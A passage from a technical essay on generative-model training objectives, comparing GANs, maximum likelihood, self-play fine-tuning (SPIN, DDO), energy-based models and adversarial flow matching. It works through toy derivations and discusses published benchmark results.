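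$$\nabla\log D_\theta=(1-D_\theta)\,\nabla\log p_\theta,\qquad \nabla\log(1-D_\theta)=-D_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta.$$

At the start of a step the model and its copy are equal, so $D_\theta$ is one half everywhere and

$$\nabla V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_c}[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The samples in the second expectation come from the model's own distribution, so it equals $\sum p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta=\sum\nabla p_\theta$. This is the gradient of a sum that is always 1, so the second expectation is zero and half the likelihood gradient remains.

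We have to differentiate $V$ before setting $D_\theta$ to one half, holding the copy fixed while the model's parameters vary. If we substitute one half first, $V$ becomes a constant and its gradient is zero.

For the coin, let the parameter $q$ be the model's probability of heads, currently 0.8. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $0.5/0.8-0.5/0.2=-1.875$. In $V$, the data contribute half of that, −0.9375, and the copy's samples contribute $-\frac12(0.8/0.8-0.2/0.2)=0$. The gradients of the log-likelihood and $V$ are both negative, so gradient ascent on either lowers $q$ towards 0.5.

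The value of $V$ shows none of this. Suppose a step takes $q$ from 0.8 to 0.7. Against the old copy, $V$ rises from −1.386 to −1.323. The method then makes a new copy, and $V$ returns to −1.386, although the negative log-likelihood has fallen from 0.916 to 0.780. $V$ therefore equals $-2\log2$ (about −1.386) at the start of every step, even though each expected gradient is exactly right up to the factor of one half.

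The result puts three methods into one game, in which they differ by where the model sits and how the generator moves.

| | NCE | Maximum likelihood | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model we want to train | Inside the discriminator | Inside the discriminator | The generator |
| Discriminator | $p_\theta/(p_\theta+p_G)$ | $p_\theta/(p_\theta+p_G)$ | A separate neural network |
| Discriminator's update | Gradient ascent on $V$ | Gradient ascent on $V$ | Gradient ascent on $V$ |
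| Generator's update | None | Copy the model | Gradient descent on $V$ |

Training a normalised model this way has no practical benefit. The classifier requires $p_\theta(x)$, and if we can compute it, we can differentiate the likelihood directly, without the extra sampling noise from the copy.

### What a GAN generator would need

Like a discriminator, a generator can follow the likelihood gradient, but not by playing the original game.

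Against a frozen discriminator, the generator lowers the average of some cost $f(x)$ over its own samples. The gradient of that average is $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[f(x)\nabla\log p_G(x)]$. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood is an average over the data instead, but we can rewrite it as an average over generated samples by weighting each one:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\nabla\log p_G(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\!\left[-\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)}\,\nabla\log p_G(x)\right].$$

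So the generator's cost must be $-r(x)$, where $r=p_{\text{data}}/p_G$, up to an additive constant. Under $V$ with an optimal discriminator, the cost is $\log(1-D^*)=-\log(1+r)$. When the generator's coin lands heads 80% of the time, $r$ is 0.625 for heads and 2.5 for tails. The likelihood cost then has a slope of $-0.625+2.5=1.875$ in the probability of heads, which matches the slope of the negative log-likelihood. The cost under $V$ has a slope of 0.767, as before.

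Goodfellow concluded that no choice of discriminator can make the two gradients match. This is a little too strong, because a discriminator that output $1-e^{-r}$ (0.465 for heads and 0.918 for tails) would make them match. But a discriminator that maximises $V$ outputs $r/(1+r)$, so the generator still can't follow the likelihood gradient when both networks play the game as written.

An optimal discriminator supplies the required ratio, since $r=D^*/(1-D^*)$. One can therefore keep the discriminator's objective and give the generator the loss $-D/(1-D)$, but the resulting gradient estimates have high variance. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the discriminator's unbounded score for three generated samples.

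| Discriminator's output | Minimax loss | Non-saturating loss | Likelihood cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |

Almost all of the likelihood gradient comes from samples that already look real, and an untrained generator hardly ever produces one. Suppose one sample in 1,000 resembles the data. The ratio $r$ averages 1 over the generator's samples, so it must be near 1,000 for that sample and near 0 for the other 999. A batch of 64 has a 94% chance of containing no realistic samples and so giving almost no gradient. A batch with one such sample gives a gradient about 16 times too large.

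### Keeping the copy for longer

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (DDO) uses the discriminator's side of the game to fine-tune image models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, begin with a model that has already finished ordinary training. They freeze one copy as a reference, let it generate the fake samples, and train a second copy with the usual discriminator loss, using

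$$D_\theta(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

This is self-contrastive estimation, except that the reference stays frozen for a whole round of fine-tuning rather than for a single step. The method needs neither a separate discriminator nor gradients through the sampling procedure, which can take dozens of network evaluations for a diffusion model.

The gradient of the loss $-V$ simplifies to

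$$\int\big(1-D_\theta(x)\big)\big(p_\theta(x)-p_{\text{data}}(x)\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

When the reference has just been copied from the model, $1-D_\theta$ is one half everywhere, so the gradient of $V$ is again half the likelihood gradient. After that, the factor varies by sample. It is above one half where the model has lowered a sample's probability since the copy, and below one half where the model has raised it. For the coin at $q=0.7$ with the reference still at 0.8, the gradient of $V$ is −0.419, while half the likelihood gradient is −0.476. These differ only in size, but with more than two outcomes the gradients can also differ in direction.

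Two practical changes take the method further from likelihood. Log-likelihoods of images can run into the thousands, which would push $D_\theta$ to 0 or 1, so Zheng and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a small number $\beta$, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. They also give the generated samples a weight $\alpha$. With a suitable $\alpha$ and an unlimited model, the optimum becomes

$$p_{\theta^*}\propto p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\;p_{\text{data}}^{\,1/\beta}.$$

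At $\beta=1$ this is the data distribution. At $\beta=0.5$, the coin model would start at 80% heads, pass 50% and end at 20%. Smaller values of $\beta$ overshoot further. With $\beta$ below 1, the objective therefore moves the model in a useful direction early in training, but its minimum is the wrong target. Zheng and colleagues stop each round early and start the next with the best model they have found as the reference.

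On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, the FID of a diffusion model improved from 1.96 to 1.26. On the 64-pixel version, a small model improved from 1.60 to 0.97. It needed only three rounds to slightly outperform a model four times its size. Each round took less than 1% of the original training iterations, though the best results took dozens of rounds. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best model so many times, presumably by the same FID score that the paper reports.

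The likelihood gradient does not explain these gains. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, continuing to train with the original diffusion loss did not improve the model. If likelihood training has converged, its gradient is zero, and an exact first step of DDO would leave the model unchanged. The improvement must therefore come from the ways DDO departs from the likelihood gradient. For diffusion models, one departure is present from the start, because DDO replaces the log-likelihood with a weighted denoising error. The term for the model's own samples then no longer cancels exactly, so even the first step can raise the error on generated images while lowering it on real ones.

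Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that maximum likelihood makes a model of limited size spread its probability too widely, and that the negative signal from generated samples reduces this spread. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It used DDO to teach language models that fill in several words at once to work in fewer steps, with the full-length process supplying the "real" samples. Compared with the usual KL objective, DDO kept the predictions more varied at the first stage, when every word was still missing, and made them much more concentrated afterwards.

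### Self-play for language models

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) had earlier described a similar procedure explicitly as a two-player game. Their method, SPIN, starts with a model already fine-tuned on a set of prompts and reference answers. A frozen copy of the model, the opponent, generates an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$. The model in training, the main player, has to distinguish $y'$ from the reference answer $y$, and it becomes the opponent in the next iteration.

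The loss compares the answers in pairs. Let

$$u=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y'|x)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a chosen constant. The loss is the average of $\log(1+e^{-u})$, and its gradient is

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y'|x)}{1+e^{u}}\right].$$

When the model is still a copy of its opponent, $u=0$ for every pair, so every denominator is 2. The opponent's answers come from the same distribution as the model's, so their term averages to zero. This leaves $\lambda/2$ times the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, so the expected first step is in the same direction as a maximum likelihood step.

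Later steps depart from it in two ways. Pairs that the model already separates well count for less. The opponent's answers also no longer cancel out of the gradient, because they come from the old model while the gradient is computed for the new one, so the loss now pushes their probability down.

Four iterations of SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter language model's average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. SPIN used 50,000 of the roughly 200,000 examples on which the model had already trained. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning over the full set gained at most one point. As with DDO, the benefit seems to come from the training the method does after it stops following the likelihood gradient.

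A later comparison was less favourable to SPIN. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the paired loss with NCE, which classifies each answer separately. In this comparison, SPIN started from a different 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 48.42 on ten benchmarks. The average peaked at 49.33 in SPIN's third iteration and fell to 48.57 by the fifth. The NCE version improved in every iteration and reached 52.43.

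One plausible reason is that SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the reference and generated answers. Wang and colleagues tracked these log-ratios and found that the reference answers became less probable under SPIN, but the probability of the generated answers fell faster. With NCE, the reference answers became more probable. Wang and colleagues also argue that SPIN's loss becomes constant when the generated answers match the reference ones, which is true if each pair consists of the same text twice. But if the two answers are drawn independently from the same distribution, the loss still has a minimum at the current model, as Chen and colleagues had proved.

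### Why the opponent copies

Copying does not look like a move that a player would choose. When a GAN generator responds fully to a frozen discriminator, it collapses onto whatever scores highest. Wang and colleagues derive the copy from a different payoff for the opponent,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(y)-\log q(y)\big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution the opponent chooses. The second term is the entropy of $q$, so this is Huszár's combination of plausibility and variety again, with the main player's model in place of the data. It equals $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which is highest when $q=p_\theta$.

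If the main player's coin model produces heads 70% of the time, an opponent without the entropy term would produce heads every time. With the term, its best response is to copy the model exactly and produce 70% heads. For a language model, finding this best response takes no computation. But the opponent's payoff is no longer the negative of the discriminator's, so this version is not zero-sum.

### A game against Nature

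An older result does give a zero-sum game whose payoff is the log-likelihood loss. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a decision maker who announces a distribution $q$ and an opponent, Nature, who chooses the true distribution $P$ from a set known to both. The decision maker's loss on an outcome $x$ is $-\log q(x)$.

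If the decision maker knew $P$, the best announcement would be $P$, and the expected loss would be the entropy of $P$. If Nature moved first, it would therefore choose the distribution with the most entropy. Grünwald and Dawid show that under general conditions this distribution is also the decision maker's safest announcement when Nature moves second, so the order of play makes no difference.

If we know only that a six-sided die's average roll is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die, the maximum-entropy distribution has the form $p(k)\propto e^{ak}$, and $a=0.371$ gives the correct average.

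| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Its entropy is 1.614 nats. Because $\log p(k)$ is linear in $k$, the expected loss depends on the true die only through its average roll. The expected loss is therefore 1.614 both for a die that shows only 3 and 6, equally often, and for one that shows only 4 and 5, equally often. Announcing a fair die would guarantee a loss of 1.792, and any announcement other than $p$ gives an expected loss above 1.614 for at least one die in the set.

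Maximum likelihood leads to the same answer. Suppose we record many rolls that average 4.5 and fit the family $p_a(k)=e^{ak}/Z(a)$, where $Z(a)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average loss is $\log Z(a)-4.5\,a$. Its derivative is the model's average roll minus 4.5, so the loss is lowest when the two averages agree. That happens at $a=0.371$, with a loss of 1.614. Minimising the negative log-likelihood within this family and maximising entropy subject to an average of 4.5 are the two players' problems in the same game.

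Unlike a discriminator or a generator, this opponent chooses the data and needs no training. The argument also relies on a fixed list of averages that Nature must match, which here contains only the average roll. Most modern models have no such list because a neural network learns its own features during training, so the result does not make their training a game against Nature.

### Energy-based models and their samplers

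The derivative for the die has a form that recurs in energy-based models, where the second player becomes a practical matter. Such a model assigns every image an energy $E_\theta(x)$, with

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{Z_\theta}.$$

Computing $Z_\theta$ would mean summing over all possible images. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood avoids $Z_\theta$, but needs samples from the model:

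$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\nabla E_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla E_\theta(x)].$$

Training an energy-based model lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) notes that this resembles the gradient of a Wasserstein GAN's critic. Unlike in a GAN, the samples come from a random search guided by the energy function, and no gradient flows back through the search. The paper credits this difference with preserving the variety that GANs lose when they collapse.

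The search is slow, so other methods train a second network to produce the samples. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) derives the resulting game. For any sampler with distribution $q$ and entropy $H(q)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[E_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[E_\theta(x)]-H(q).$$

The gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The sampler lowers the right-hand side and the energy model raises it, so the game is zero-sum. The sampler's best response is a copy of the model, for the same reason as in self-play, but now a network has to learn the copy.

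When the sampler is imperfect, the energy model maximises an upper bound on the likelihood, unlike a variational autoencoder, which maximises a lower bound. The true likelihood may therefore be worse than the reported number. *No MCMC for me* (2020) trains the energy model and sampler this way and finds the bound tight enough in practice to reach high likelihoods on high-dimensional data.

A small example shows what the sampler changes. Let the data follow $N(0,1)$, and let $E_\psi(x)=x^2/2-\psi x$, so that the model is $N(\psi,1)$. The sampler produces $N(s,1)$. Apart from a constant, the true log-likelihood is $-\psi^2/2$, while the game's objective is

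$$\frac{s^2}{2}-\psi s.$$

If the sampler always matches the model, then $s=\psi$ and the two expressions are equal. Suppose instead that the model is at $\psi=1$ and the sampler is still at $s=0$. The true value is −0.5, but the objective is 0, as it would be for a perfect model. The objective's gradient with respect to $\psi$ is also 0, although the likelihood gradient is −1.

The game also changes the training dynamics. Gradient ascent on the likelihood brings $\psi$ straight to 0, with an eigenvalue of −1. When the model and the sampler both take small steps at the same rate, the eigenvalues are $-0.5\pm0.866i$, and training spirals in. If the sampler learns at least four times as fast as the model, the rotation disappears.

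### Objective or method of computation

The likelihood in this example is the same function of $\psi$ throughout, and the game comes from how we compute it. A language model can compute its likelihood directly or use a copy of itself as a perfect opponent. Either way, the expected updates follow the gradient of a single function, so they cannot rotate. Describing this training as a game is mathematically correct but predicts nothing that the likelihood doesn't already predict. An energy-based model with a learned sampler also has a fixed objective, but its training can circle and its losses can be misleading because the sampler lags behind the model.

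By the same standard, the original GAN problem also has a fixed objective, $\max_D V$. GANs are more like a game in practice because the discriminator's best response takes a lot of computation to find and changes with every generator update, so training almost always uses an outdated one.

Calling maximum likelihood a game has also been useful for inventing methods. The likelihood alone gives no obvious reason to keep an old copy of a model and train against its samples. In the game, this is what happens when the opponent moves less often, and both DDO and SPIN work this way. Their first step is a likelihood step, but their gains come from later steps, for which a falling negative log-likelihood is no longer the right measure of progress.

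## What changes when only the objective changes?

One can test how much an objective matters by changing the loss while keeping the networks and data the same, then comparing the results. In practice, something else nearly always changes too, such as the amount of computation or the optimiser's settings.

### The same game with different divergences

Many researchers once thought that GAN images were sharp because of the divergence that GANs were meant to minimize. Suppose the data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, and the model is a single Gaussian. Maximum likelihood gives the model a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. About 25% of its samples then fall between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the data lie. Minimizing the reverse KL instead places the Gaussian near one cluster and leaves the other uncovered. If samples from the middle correspond to blurry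 images, a variational autoencoder should produce blurry images. A GAN should produce sharp images with little variety, because the JS divergence behaves somewhat more like the reverse KL.

Goodfellow abandoned this explanation in 2016 because f-GAN generators trained on the KL divergence from data to model still made sharp images. They also still produced few kinds of sample, which he attributed to the training procedure. He was less sure why the images were sharp. The cause might be the type of model, since a typical variational autoencoder adds simple Gaussian noise to its decoder's output and a GAN generator need not. It might also be the approximations that GAN training makes.

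A weakness of the test is that a discriminator estimates only a lower bound on the KL divergence, so these generators may never have come close to minimising it. But the same is true of the JS divergence in an ordinary GAN, so this weakness doesn't support the old explanation.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger comparison of seven GAN losses. They used nearly the same architecture for every loss and the same tuning budget of 100 random hyperparameter settings on each of four datasets. They then retrained with the best setting for each loss and dataset 50 times, from different starting weights. The table gives the mean FIDs, excluding outlier runs.

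| Loss | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN (autoencoder as discriminator) | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
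| Variational autoencoder, for comparison | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no loss clearly dominates and none consistently outperforms the non-saturating loss. The ranking changes with the dataset. The Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty was the best model on faces and the worst GAN on digits.

Still, the results are less even than the conclusion suggests. The Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights had a lower mean than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, although by only 0.1 on digits. On faces, the gradient-penalty version beat the non-saturating GAN by 25 points, with standard deviations between runs of 1.0 and 3.3, respectively.

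The effect of tuning is harder to dispute. Results for each loss varied so much with its settings that a worse loss with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. Anyone who tunes a new loss more carefully than the losses it is compared with can therefore report an improvement that comes from the tuning.

This study can't quite show that the choice of divergence has little to do with how realistic the images are, although Schäfer and colleagues cite it as evidence of that. Most of the losses shared a discriminator architecture, so the distances that the discriminators measured may have been similar even where the formulas differed. Some losses also came with a gradient penalty, so a difference between two rows may be due to the penalty. Lucic and colleagues themselves expected that larger networks and harder images might reveal larger differences. In the R3GAN experiments,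 switching to a relativistic loss did improve coverage.

### One network trained by likelihood and by a critic

Comparing a GAN with a variational autoencoder changes the model as well as the objective. In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) kept the model the same by using a normalising flow as the generator, which has an exact likelihood even when a critic trains it. They trained the flow by maximum likelihood, as a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, and on a weighted sum of the two objectives. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

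| Objective | Inception score (higher is better) | Negative log-likelihood, bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Both | 3.90 | 4.21 |

A model that treats all 256 values of every colour number as equally likely needs 8 bits per number. The adversarially trained flow therefore had a worse likelihood than uniform random noise, although its samples scored almost twice as high as those of the likelihood-trained flow.

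During training, the adversarial model's likelihood kept getting worse on both the training and validation images, even as its samples improved. If the model had been memorising the training images, the two likelihood curves would have separated. The critic's loss fell as the samples improved, so it was the better guide to sample quality in this experiment.

The Ermon Group's blog post on the work, *Flow-GAN*, attributes the poor likelihoods to a strong preference for distributions with "small" support, meaning the generator puts its samples in too little of the space. A one-dimensional example shows how differently two objectives can penalize this. If the data are $N(0,1)$ and the generator's standard deviation is 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.72, but the KL divergence from data to model is 47 nats. If the generator is this narrow in thousands of directions, the KL divergence is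 many times larger.

On handwritten digits, training on the sum of the two objectives gave a slightly better likelihood and sample score than training on either objective alone. On CIFAR-10, both results fell between those of the two separate objectives.

Grover and colleagues also tried a model that involves almost no learning. It puts a small Gaussian on every training image, and only the width has to be chosen. At a suitable width, it beat the adversarial flow on both likelihood and sample score. Its samples are training images with a little noise added, so a good sample score here doesn't show that a model has learned rather than copied.

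The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the likelihood and adversarial runs used different batch sizes and optimiser settings. An invertible network is also an unusual GAN generator. But the direction of the difference agrees with Wu and colleagues' estimates for ordinary decoders.

### Temperature as the missing control

Text allows another direct comparison, since a language model can be trained with either objective. Early language GANs seemed to produce better sentences than likelihood-trained models. The usual explanation was that a GAN generator conditions on its own earlier words during training, which should keep errors from accumulating, a problem scheduled sampling was also meant to fix.

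*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out a simpler possibility, that adversarial training may have much the same effect as lowering a language model's temperature. Sampling at temperature $\alpha$ raises each next-word probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A lower temperature makes the text safer and less varied. If adversarial training does the same, a comparison at temperature 1 credits the GAN with a gain that the language model could get by changing one setting.

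The test used a standard benchmark in which a small random network generates the "real" text, so the true probability of any sentence is known. A model's score is the average negative log-probability of its samples under that network, and lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
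| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1 the likelihood model scores worst in the table, but at 0.4 it beats every GAN. The last row shows why the score is a poor measure, since the model repeats a single sentence at that temperature. Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety, which gave each model a curve instead of a point. At every level of variety, the likelihood model produced better text than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning.

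On image captions, LeakGAN and the likelihood model matched real text equally well; both scored 0.21 on a five-word measure of phrase overlap. But LeakGAN's captions repeated one another more, scoring 0.51 on the corresponding measure of repetition, compared with 0.38 for the likelihood model.

Caccia and colleagues gave the GAN the advantage in tuning. They built their own, combining the best features of several earlier ones, and ran 300 trials. They ran a sixth as many for the likelihood model, which used the same code with adversarial training switched off. The best GANs had long likelihood pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so they stayed close to the models that maximum likelihood had produced. When adversarial training began, the output became much less varied and the generator's loss on held-out text rose sharply.

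This is good evidence against the GANs of the time, but weaker evidence against adversarial objectives for text in general. Words are discrete, so the discriminator's gradient cannot pass through them to the generator, and these GANs relied on noisy reinforcement learning instead. Caccia and colleagues thought this difficulty did more harm than the accumulating errors that adversarial training was meant to cure. *InitialGAN* (2022) described what it called the first language GAN to outperform maximum likelihood without any pretraining. It was slow to train because it had to generate text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process a whole sentence in parallel during training.

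### A learned loss for flow matching

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative recent comparison in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*. They start with two image generators that have already gained about as much as they can from flow matching, a maximum-likelihood-style method, and continue training them with a discriminator. The generators keep their architecture and still take many small steps per image.

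Write $G$ for the network's prediction at a partly noisy image $x_t$, $\bar v$ for the direction from image to noise in one training pair, and $v$ for the ideal prediction, the average of $\bar v$ over all pairs that produce $x_t$. The new method replaces the squared error with a discriminator $D(x_t,t)$ that assigns a number to each noisy image. The score of a direction $u$ is the rate at which that number changes along it:

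$$S(u)=\nabla_x D(x_t,t)\cdot u+\frac{\partial D}{\partial t}(x_t,t).$$

The discriminator lowers $(S(\bar v)-1)^2+(S(G)+1)^2$, averaged over the training pairs, and the generator lowers $(S(G)-1)^2$.

The score has this form because a single prediction cannot match many directions at once. $S$ is linear in the direction, apart from a constant, so its average over the directions $\bar v$ equals its value at their average $v$. The generator can therefore meet the discriminator's criterion by predicting $v$. If the discriminator took the direction as an ordinary input, it would keep pushing the generator towards individual directions, and training would oscillate.

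Lin and colleagues argue that both objectives have the same ideal solution. A network with unlimited capacity would learn $v$ exactly under either, and would then reproduce the training images. A real network only approximates $v$, and the loss determines which errors it makes. Suppose the target is $(1,0)$, and compare squared error with a loss that counts errors in the second coordinate 100 times as much. Both losses are zero only at the target. But if the model can only output the same number twice, $(a,a)$, squared error is lowest at $a=0.5$, while the weighted loss is lowest at about $a=0.01$.

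We can work out how the discriminator weights errors if it is free to choose its slope at every point. Let $e=v-G$ be the generator's error and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the directions $\bar v$ at $x_t$. A steep slope is costly where those directions vary a lot, because it makes $S(\bar v)$ vary too. Minimising over the slope leaves a discriminator loss of

$$\frac{4}{2+q},\qquad q=e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e.$$

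With a perfect generator, $q=0$ and the loss is 2. An error of 0.1 along a direction in which $\bar v$ has a standard deviation of 1 reduces the loss only to 1.99. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same error reduces the loss to 1.33, so the discriminator detects the error easily, even though the squared error is the same in both cases.

The directions vary most where the clean image is still uncertain. This discriminator is therefore most sensitive to changes that no plausible image would show, and less sensitive to changes that would turn one plausible image into another. A real discriminator has shared weights and can only approximate this weighting, but the calculation gives some support to the claim by Lin and colleagues that a discriminator can account for the shape of the data.

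Tests of the method used ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. SiT works on compressed images and JiT on pixels. Guidance is a common technique that exaggerates the features of the requested class, and the table gives FIDs for images generated without it.

| Model | Original | 10 more epochs of flow matching | 10 epochs with a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, after 1,400 epochs | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
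| JiT, after 600 epochs | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |

More flow matching didn't help, so the improvement did not come simply from training for longer. The JiT control is less convincing than the SiT one because it became clearly worse than the model it started from, and Lin and colleagues could not fix this. The starting model's 7.17 is therefore a fairer baseline for JiT than the control's 9.30.

### Other explanations for the gain

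Extra computation probably does not explain why SiT's FID halved. Each epoch with a discriminator took about 4.8 times as long as an epoch of flow matching, so ten took as long as 48, and the model had already trained for 1,400. Lin and colleagues count the images seen by both networks, train only the discriminator for the first two epochs, and then update it 16 times for every generator update. The generator therefore saw only about half an epoch of images, and most of the extra computation went into training the discriminator, which defines the generator's loss.

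Guidance makes images more typical and less varied, much as a low temperature does for text. A fair test should therefore compare the models across guidance strengths, just as language GANs should be compared across temperatures. When Lin and colleagues did this, the best FID for SiT improved from 2.06 to 1.53, but for JiT it improved only from 1.86 to 1.80. For JiT, guidance alone could have achieved nearly all of the gain.

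SiT's gain is harder to dismiss. The table compares the original model with mild guidance to the new model without guidance. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

| SiT model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no guidance | 8.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Original, guidance 1.2 | 3.65 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
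| With a discriminator, no guidance | 3.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Guidance lowered the FID at the expense of variety, whereas the discriminator improved precision and recall together.

FID may favour the method because it compares images by the features of a trained classifier, and a discriminator is also a trained network that may respond to similar features. Tests of text-to-image models instead check whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on one dataset, with and without a discriminator. With guidance, it scored 0.85 on the GenEval benchmark with the discriminator and 0.81 without. On DPG-Bench the scores were 85.2 and 83.7, although the original model, trained on different data, had scored 86.4. The discriminator therefore helped on these tests too, but less than on FID. None of the tests checks for memorised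 images, and memorising would improve the FID.

Another explanation may be that the learned measure of error produces the results and the contest is incidental. If so, a good enough frozen network could replace the discriminator, much as a frozen encoder does in drifting models. Lin and colleagues expect a generator to exploit the weaknesses of any fixed network, but did not test one as a control.

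Without guidance, the FID was 3.54 for the non-saturating adversarial loss, 3.63 for least squares and 4.00 for a hinge loss. With guidance, all three were between 1.53 and 1.58. The result of this small comparison is similar to what Lucic and colleagues found. Replacing squared error with any of the three adversarial losses mattered far more than the choice among them.

The gains also depended on settings that flow matching doesn't have. With 8 discriminator updates per generator update instead of 16, training diverged and the FID rose to 295. Raising the learning rate fivefold had nearly the same result. Training twice as long didn't improve the results further, and a smaller model trained from scratch with a discriminator learned more slowly than one trained by flow matching.

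### Teaching one language model to imitate another

A 2025 experiment on language models includes the frozen-discriminator control. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. The standard method is maximum likelihood on those answers. In the adversarial version, a discriminator reads the teacher's answer $y_t$ and the student's answer $y_s$ to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's higher, using the loss

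$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(y_s)\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

The student then trained with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's score as its reward. Both methods ran for three epochs, and the adversarial student's first epoch used ordinary maximum likelihood. GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale where 50 means an answer is as good as GPT-4o's own.

| Student | Likelihood, chat test | Adversarial, chat test | Likelihood, three other tests | Adversarial, three other tests |
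|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

The adversarial student won every comparison, and human judges also preferred it. On the three tests with prompts from other sources, the likelihood-trained Qwen students barely improved on the models they started from. The 14-billion-parameter likelihood-trained student shared more phrases with the teacher than its adversarial counterpart did but scored lower, which suggests that it had learned the teacher's wording better than the teacher's way of answering.

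However, Chi and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.8 and measured only quality. In a toy version of the task, their adversarial student concentrated on part of the teacher's distribution, while the likelihood student spread over all of it. Caccia and colleagues found that lowering the temperature could close the gap in this situation. Without a temperature sweep, it is unclear how much of the adversarial student's advantage would remain at lower temperatures.

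To test whether the contest itself mattered, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on the answers of a student that had finished its likelihood epoch, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the new student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. In this case, a learned measure of quality had to keep adapting to the student. The coin generator that switched to all tails against a frozen discriminator failed for the same reason.

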